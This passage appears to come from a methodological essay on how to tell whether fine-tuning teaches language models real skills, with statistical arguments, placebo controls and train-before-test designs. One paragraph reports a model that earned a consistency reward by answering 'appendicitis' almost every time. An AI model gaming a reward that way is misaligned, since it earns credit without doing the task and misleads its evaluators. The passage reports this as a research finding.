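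But a model can also acquire a skill by combining existing parts in a new way. For example, a tuned model that replaces a word and encrypts the replacement could be using existing circuits for copying and for shifting letters, and still have learned something new. To show that an internal change gives a model a skill, researchers could tune a base model on relevant data and on a matched control dataset, find a change that only the relevant data produced, and transplant it into the base model. If the transplanted change improved performance on new problems, that would be much better evidence of a learned skill than a similarity score. None of these studies combines all three steps.

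### Losses that can be reversed

Tuned models sometimes do worse than their base models on tests of knowledge. Tuning may have erased some knowledge, or the model may still have it but no longer respond well to that kind of test. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tried to distinguish these cases by reversing the tuning. They tuned Llama-2 models for ten epochs, or passes through the instruction data. They then trained copies from different stages of the tuning on ordinary web text to make them write like base models again.

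The web text contained as many tokens as one epoch of the instruction data. The researchers chose passages that LLaMA already predicted well, to avoid teaching the models anything new. The treatment succeeded in returning the models' perplexity on other web text to that of the original base model.

Whether training on web text fully restored the model's knowledge depended on how long the instruction tuning had lasted. After the early epochs of tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B mostly scored below its original level on MMLU and ARC, a test of science and common-sense questions. Training on web text brought the scores back to the original level or slightly above it. Zhang and colleagues call this pseudo forgetting. After the late epochs, training on web text raised the scores but left them clearly below the original level, which they call actual forgetting.

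The recovery after the early epochs is good evidence that much of the apparently lost knowledge had remained in the model, since easily predicted web pages are unlikely to have taught it the answers again. The failure to recover after the late epochs is less conclusive, because more web text or a better prompt might have recovered more. The differences are also only a few percentage points, and a base model given the same additional web text would have been a fairer comparison than the original base model. Still, the results suggest that tuning mostly hides knowledge at first and may damage it if continued for long.

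A change of prompt can produce an even larger apparent loss, as an oddity in the medical study shows. To demonstrate the importance of the tuning vector, the researchers subtracted it from the medical version of Llama-3-8B. By definition, this gives back the base model, so its scores should be those of the base model. They were nowhere near them:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Average on ten medical tests (%) | Answers in a valid format (%) |
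|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.5 | 94.7 |
| Medical model with the tuning vector subtracted | 25.3 | 54.7 |
| Medical model | 72.4 | 99.6 |

The researchers say they prompted the model in the second row in the same way as the medical model. A different prompt for the base model would explain how the same weights could score 44 points lower, although a mistake in the subtraction is also possible. The loss varied by test. The two versions scored about the same on BioRed, a test about relations between genes, diseases and drugs, but the score on CareQA, a set of clinical questions, fell from 59.4 to 9.4 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same subtraction gave almost exactly the base model's average.

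The apparent gain from medical tuning depends heavily on the baseline: it is 47 points over the second row but three over the first. The three-point gain is uncertain because the percentages imply that six of the ten tests had between 11 and 31 questions.

The same study shows that a low score in one subject after training on another doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. Qwen's maths model averaged only 14.6 per cent on the medical tests, while the medical version of Qwen averaged 80.2. But the maths model scored 90 per cent on BioRed and 0.2 per cent on MedQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. The MedQA score is so low that most of the answers must have been in a form that the scoring program couldn't use.

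## What the same gain from any data says about understanding

Suppose a model gains as much on a medical exam from tuning on recipes as from tuning on medical questions. It is tempting to conclude that the tuning taught it no medicine, and then that the model doesn't understand medicine. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Relevant and irrelevant tuning data change the score by the same amount.
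2. If tuning had taught the model the domain, relevant data would have helped more.
3. So tuning did not teach the model the domain.
4. A model that understood the domain would have gained more from relevant data.
5. So the model does not understand the domain.

Researchers rarely defend the whole argument. Ghosh and colleagues stop at step 3, claiming that instruction tuning doesn't improve knowledge or skills. Munjal and colleagues come closer to step 5 when they suggest that tuned models rely on prompting patterns instead of intrinsic reasoning, but they say they are not drawing a causal conclusion about tuning. A good enough experiment can support the argument up to step 3, but the move from there to step 5 fails even if the experiment is perfect.

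### Whether the gains are equal

The best support for step 1 comes from nearly equal gains that hold up across training runs, such as OLMo-7B's gains on MMLU in the data swap by Itzhak and colleagues.

Many comparisons have a single run and a few hundred questions, and then the lack of a significant difference means little. Suppose one copy of a model trains on medical questions and another on recipes, and each gets 60 per cent of a 500-question exam right. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

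$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.6\times 0.4}{500}}\approx 0.031$$

and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to +6 points. An experiment of this size would miss a real six-point advantage about half the time. The interval also leaves out the variation between training runs, which only several seeds can reveal.

To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say two points, and accept equality only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With independent scores near 60 per cent, this takes more than 3,200 questions even if the two scores are identical. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces the number, because both tend to answer the same questions correctly.

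Two models with equal averages can also get different questions right. If each answers 300 correctly, they may have only 260 of those in common. Each is then right on 40 questions that the other gets wrong, so McNemar's test, a standard test that counts only such questions, would show no difference in accuracy. But if the medical copy's 40 are mostly about drug doses, it may well have learned something about doses and lost something else. Two training runs on the same data will also differ on some questions, and comparing them shows how much disagreement to expect by chance.

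Some comparisons contradict step 1. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. The model's MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, although all four were meant to teach reasoning.

### What relevant data should have added

The argument for step 2 is that medical questions contain facts that recipes don't, so if the model learned those facts and the exam tests them, the medical data should improve scores more. A well-controlled experiment in structural engineering shows that relevant data can improve scores much more than irrelevant data.

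*OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tuned Qwen3-8B on written descriptions of steel building frames. A simulation calculated how much each storey deforms under a sideways load, and the model had to work out which deforms most. The training frames had three or four storeys and the test frames had five or six, so the model couldn't succeed by recalling particular frames.

All versions of the training data used the same descriptions and differed only in the question and answer at the end. The answer was a full ranking of the storeys in one version, the largest deformation as a number in another, and whether the frame stays within a safety limit in another. A placebo version paired a ranking question with a shuffled ranking as the answer. At test time, every prompt included two worked examples to show the required format. The table gives the share of frames for which the model put the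 right storey first. The tuned models' scores are averages over three seeds.

| Training answers | Original frame | After strengthening the weakest storey |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Storey that deforms most | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Largest deformation, as a number | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Pass or fail | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Shuffled ranking (placebo) | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| No tuning | 0.30 | 0.16 |

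Correct rankings gave twice the placebo's score on the original frames, so the content of the answers mattered a great deal. The format caused the apparent loss of ability in the model tuned on pass-or-fail answers. That model scored 0.15 without worked examples, below the untuned model's 0.25, but 0.32 with them, about the same as the untuned model.

Some of the successful models' accuracy may come from regularities in the descriptions. A classifier based only on which words appeared scored 0.63 on frames of this kind. But on a harder set, where that classifier did little better than chance, the model trained on rankings still scored 0.66. Li and colleagues also reworded the test descriptions, which changed the scores by at most 0.03.

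The same experiment shows how step 2 can go wrong. The pass-or-fail answers were correct and came from the same simulation of the same frames. The model tuned on them learned to predict whether a frame would pass, but it was no better than the placebo at finding the weakest storey. Someone who had tried only that dataset might have concluded that tuning can't teach structural mechanics, when answers in a different form would have taught a good deal of it.

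Relevant data can also produce no detectably larger gain than other data because there is too little of it. Suppose an exam could test 50,000 facts in a field, and the model knows 60 per cent of them. A tuning set of 1,000 random facts from the field contains about 400 that the model doesn't know. Even if the model learns all 400, its expected score on a random sample of questions rises by only 400/50,000, or 0.8 percentage points. A 500-question exam has almost no chance of detecting a gain that small.

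A ceiling has a similar effect, since no dataset can raise a score of 96 per cent by more than four points. Relevant data may also add little if pretraining already covered the field. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes the extreme case for specialist data added during pretraining, where the general data already have the same distribution, so adding more specialist data provides no new signal. The same reasoning applies to facts in a tuning set.

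A tuning dataset may also be unrelated to the test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents improve with practice on business tasks, warns that if the practice and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement doesn't show that an agent can't learn. The same caution applies to *LLM-as-Jev*, which found that scores on MMLU and TriviaQA stayed almost flat however much tuning data it used, and concluded that tuning can't add world knowledge. Neither benchmark was in the tuning data, so we would expect roughly flat scores even if tuning can teach facts.

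Step 3 is therefore reasonable only as a narrow claim that a particular dataset, in this amount and form, added little that the test could detect beyond what the control data added.

### From no extra gain to no understanding

Step 4 is most plausible if we think of understanding as a foundation for further learning. A physicist will get more from a graduate textbook than someone who has never studied physics. By analogy, a model that gets nothing extra from a thousand medical cases may lack the basic knowledge it needs to learn from them.

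However, the physicist will learn little from a school textbook. A model can fail to benefit from relevant data because it knows too little or because it already knows what the data contain, and step 4 leaves out the second possibility. Many defenders of step 3, including Ren and colleagues, believe that the model already has the knowledge. If they are right, we should expect equal gains from a model that knows the field well.

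A more basic problem is that a gain measures how much a score changed, while understanding concerns how good the model is at the subject. A four-option test shows the difference. Take two models that give valid answers to 40 per cent of the questions before tuning and 90 per cent afterwards, whatever the tuning data. One model guesses. The other is right 80 per cent of the time when it gives a valid answer. Multiplying format compliance by accuracy among valid answers gives their scores:

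| | Before tuning (%) | After medical data (%) | After legal data (%) | After recipes (%) | Accuracy among valid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing model | 10 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Knowledgeable model | 32 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 80 |

Each shift is uniform across the datasets. Steps 1 and 3 are true of both models, but step 5 is true only of the guessing model. Comparing results between datasets can't distinguish the two models, but measuring their accuracy among valid answers can.

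The size of the gain is also a poor guide. The knowledgeable model gained 40 points without learning anything about medicine, because each additional valid answer was likely to be right. If its compliance had risen from 40 to only about 56 per cent, it would have gained 12.5 points, the same as the guessing model.

In this example, a score of 72 per cent rules out guessing, but raw scores are often less clear. If the knowledgeable model gave valid answers only 30 per cent of the time, it would score 24 per cent, the same as a guessing model that gave valid answers 96 per cent of the time. T0 was a real case of this kind, since it beat random guessing only under constrained decoding in Kung and Peng's experiments.

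Even 80 per cent accuracy among valid answers doesn't show that the model understands the domain, since it might have memorised the exam or be relying on the wording of the questions. But evidence against understanding would then have to come from altered questions, not from equal gains across different datasets.

### Explanations that predict equal gains

Psychologists who study animals face a similar problem. As *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes, they have to consider an animal's evolutionary history, previous training and familiarity with the equipment before they credit it with an ability. They try to rule out other ways it could have solved the task, and they use batteries of tests because one test rarely rules them all out.

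One possible explanation for language models is that tuning on any dataset makes some of the same useful changes to the weights. *GAIN* (2026) presents a tuning method that only strengthens or weakens features a model already has. The paper used it to tune separate model copies on five domains and found that tuning on one improved performance on others. Most of the changes were specific to a domain, but 20 to 40 per cent of their variance was common to all five. Keeping only the common part preserved 81 per cent of the benefit to other domains. The paper suggests that this part corrects feature weights that pretraining left slightly wrong for text in general.

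That explanation is plausible, but the percentages may exaggerate how much the domains have in common. If the common part is the average of the five sets of changes, it includes a fifth of the test domain's own changes, so even five unrelated sets of equal variance would appear to share 20 per cent of their variance. Leaving the test domain out of the average would give a fairer estimate.

The main explanations for equal gains make different predictions about further tests:

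| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The experiment was too small to find a difference | More questions and seeds reveal one |
| The models improved on different questions | They disagree more than two runs on the same data do, and in a consistent pattern |
| The test was too easy | Relevant data win on harder questions |
| The relevant data were too few or in the wrong form | More data, or another form of answer, produces a larger gain |
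| All the datasets taught the answer format | Constrained decoding removes most of the gain |
| The base model already knew the field | With worked examples in its prompt, it matches the tuned model, including on altered problems |
| All the datasets taught a general skill | Accuracy among valid answers rises on many subjects, beyond what the base model achieves with good prompts and repeated attempts |
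| All the datasets made the same useful change to the weights | Transplanting the common part, calculated without the test domain, reproduces the gain |
| The model had memorised the test | The gain disappears on newly written questions |
| The model lacks the relevant ability | Accuracy among valid answers stays at chance with every prompt and in every format |

Several of these can be true of the same model. The last row describes the only case in which the model doesn't understand the field, and even there the evidence is its accuracy among valid answers, not the equal gains.

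### A design that separates them

An experiment that could distinguish most of these explanations would start with a control dataset on another subject, in a similar format. Li and colleagues' placebo is a closer match because only the answers differ, but wrong answers can themselves harm the model. After the weakest storey had been strengthened, the placebo model scored 0.11, compared with 0.16 without tuning. Using both kinds of control would be safer.

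The models should then take two tests, one in the domain and one on an unrelated subject. Relevant data may be better than the control in ways that have nothing to do with the domain, such as clearer writing, and the unrelated test helps to measure that. Let $S_{d,t}$ be the score on test $t$ after tuning on dataset $d$. The difference-in-differences estimate, a method that economists use to evaluate policies, is

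$$\Delta = \big(S_{\text{relevant, domain}} - S_{\text{control, domain}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{relevant, unrelated}} - S_{\text{control, unrelated}}\big)$$

Suppose a model tuned on medical data scores 60 per cent on a medical test and 57 on a legal one, while the same base model tuned on recipes scores 56 on both. The medical data's advantage over recipes is four points in medicine and one in law, so the estimate is the difference, three points. Using gains over the base model instead of final scores gives the same answer, because the base model's scores cancel.

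The estimate assumes that any general advantage of the medical data would raise both test scores by the same number of points. This assumption can easily fail if the datasets differ in how often they get the model to answer in a valid format. Suppose the model is right on 80 per cent of its valid medical answers and 40 per cent of its valid legal ones. Training on medical data raises the share of valid answers to 90 per cent on both tests, and training on recipes raises it to 80 per cent. The medical data then lead by 72 − 64 = 8 points in medicine and 36 − 32 = 4 points in law. The estimate is the difference between these leads, four points, although neither dataset taught the model anything about either subject. Constrained decoding would avoid this error.

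Combining four scores also adds uncertainty. If the scores are independent and all near 60 per cent, with 500 questions per test, the 95 per cent interval extends about 8.6 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to three points takes around 4,100 questions per test. Pairing the answers by question would help, but researchers would still need several training seeds.

The base model should take the same tests with a few worked examples in its prompt, and preferably with many attempts per question. If it matches the tuned model, tuning probably elicited an existing ability. Testing in more than one prompt format would also be useful. *Amuro and Char* (2024) tuned versions of OLMo saved at different stages of pretraining and found that matching the test format to the tuning format was crucial for early versions, while later ones coped better with a change. A low score in a single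 format could therefore reflect either poor knowledge or too little pretraining to follow instructions well.

Finally, all the models, including the base model, should attempt altered problems. If the estimate is clearly positive, remains so on altered problems, and the model trained on the relevant data can do things the base model can't do even with examples and repeated attempts, that is good evidence that the model acquired a skill. If the interval lies within a small margin around zero, that is good evidence that this dataset taught nothing specific to the domain. Neither result measures how well the model understands the field, which has to be judged by its accuracy on the altered problems.

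### Giving every model the same practice

Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because one model may have been trained more on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the test's own questions to be in the training data. The three researchers propose giving every model the same ample training on that kind of task before the test, which later work calls train-before-test.

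Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models. At the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap was small and not statistically significant.

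They say that performance equalised, which is a stronger claim than a non-significant difference supports. For MMLU, they have better evidence from a test without further training. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers, instead of listing the options and asking for a letter. The gap between newer and older models became small and non-significant here too. So the newer models' higher MMLU scores probably came mostly from being better at the multiple-choice format rather than from knowing more.

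The result for maths is harder to interpret because 600,000 problems can teach a lot of mathematics. Enough training will erase a head start whether it came from familiarity with the test or from real skill, so equal scores afterwards don't show which kind was erased.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after training, so two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88 per cent of pairs on average, up from 76 per cent.

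Zhang and colleagues say the method measures a model's potential rather than its performance on release. Potential differs from present understanding, since a model might rank highly because it learns quickly from the practice data. But for base models, how well they predicted ordinary text before any tuning was already a good guide to their ranking afterwards (τ = 0.78), which suggests that much of the ranking reflects differences from pretraining.

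Many benchmarks have no suitable training data, and Wang and Heckel's 16-point spread shows how much the choice of data can matter. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The model is first trained on one question with a known answer. It then writes 32 answers to each test question and is rewarded for those that match the most common answer. This second stage uses the test questions but not their correct answers.

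Like training with random rewards, the second stage can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, good or bad. The final score therefore roughly reflects how often the model's most common answer was right before this stage. The method doesn't work well for tasks such as writing code, where correct solutions can differ widely, so agreement is a poor guide to correctness.

On a test of clinical diagnosis, Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9 per cent before this training and 42.3 per cent afterwards. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4 to 86 per cent. Neither had a separate set of medical training data. The first stage was essential on this test. When Wang and Heckel left it out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model answered "appendicitis" in 99.93 per cent of its responses and scored 25.0 per cent, because it could earn the reward just by giving consistent answers. Gemma-3-1B's final score is well above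 that, so the model probably knew some medicine that didn't show in its first score.

Wang and Heckel also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other groups had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After the two-stage training, the gap almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

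The size of that change is uncertain. The 27-point gap comes from scores reported in other papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. They limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. One specialised version of Llama scored 50.0 per cent on MATH-500 in its original paper but 46.3 after the extra training, so differences in testing may have lowered some scores. But its base model rose from 0.6 to 40.5 per cent, and a change in test settings is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

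One kind of tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, still did better than the base model after both had the same practice. It had trained on solutions from a much stronger reasoning model. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning in a way that task familiarity doesn't explain. To test that more directly, researchers could give the base model many more attempts at the problems that only the distilled model solves.
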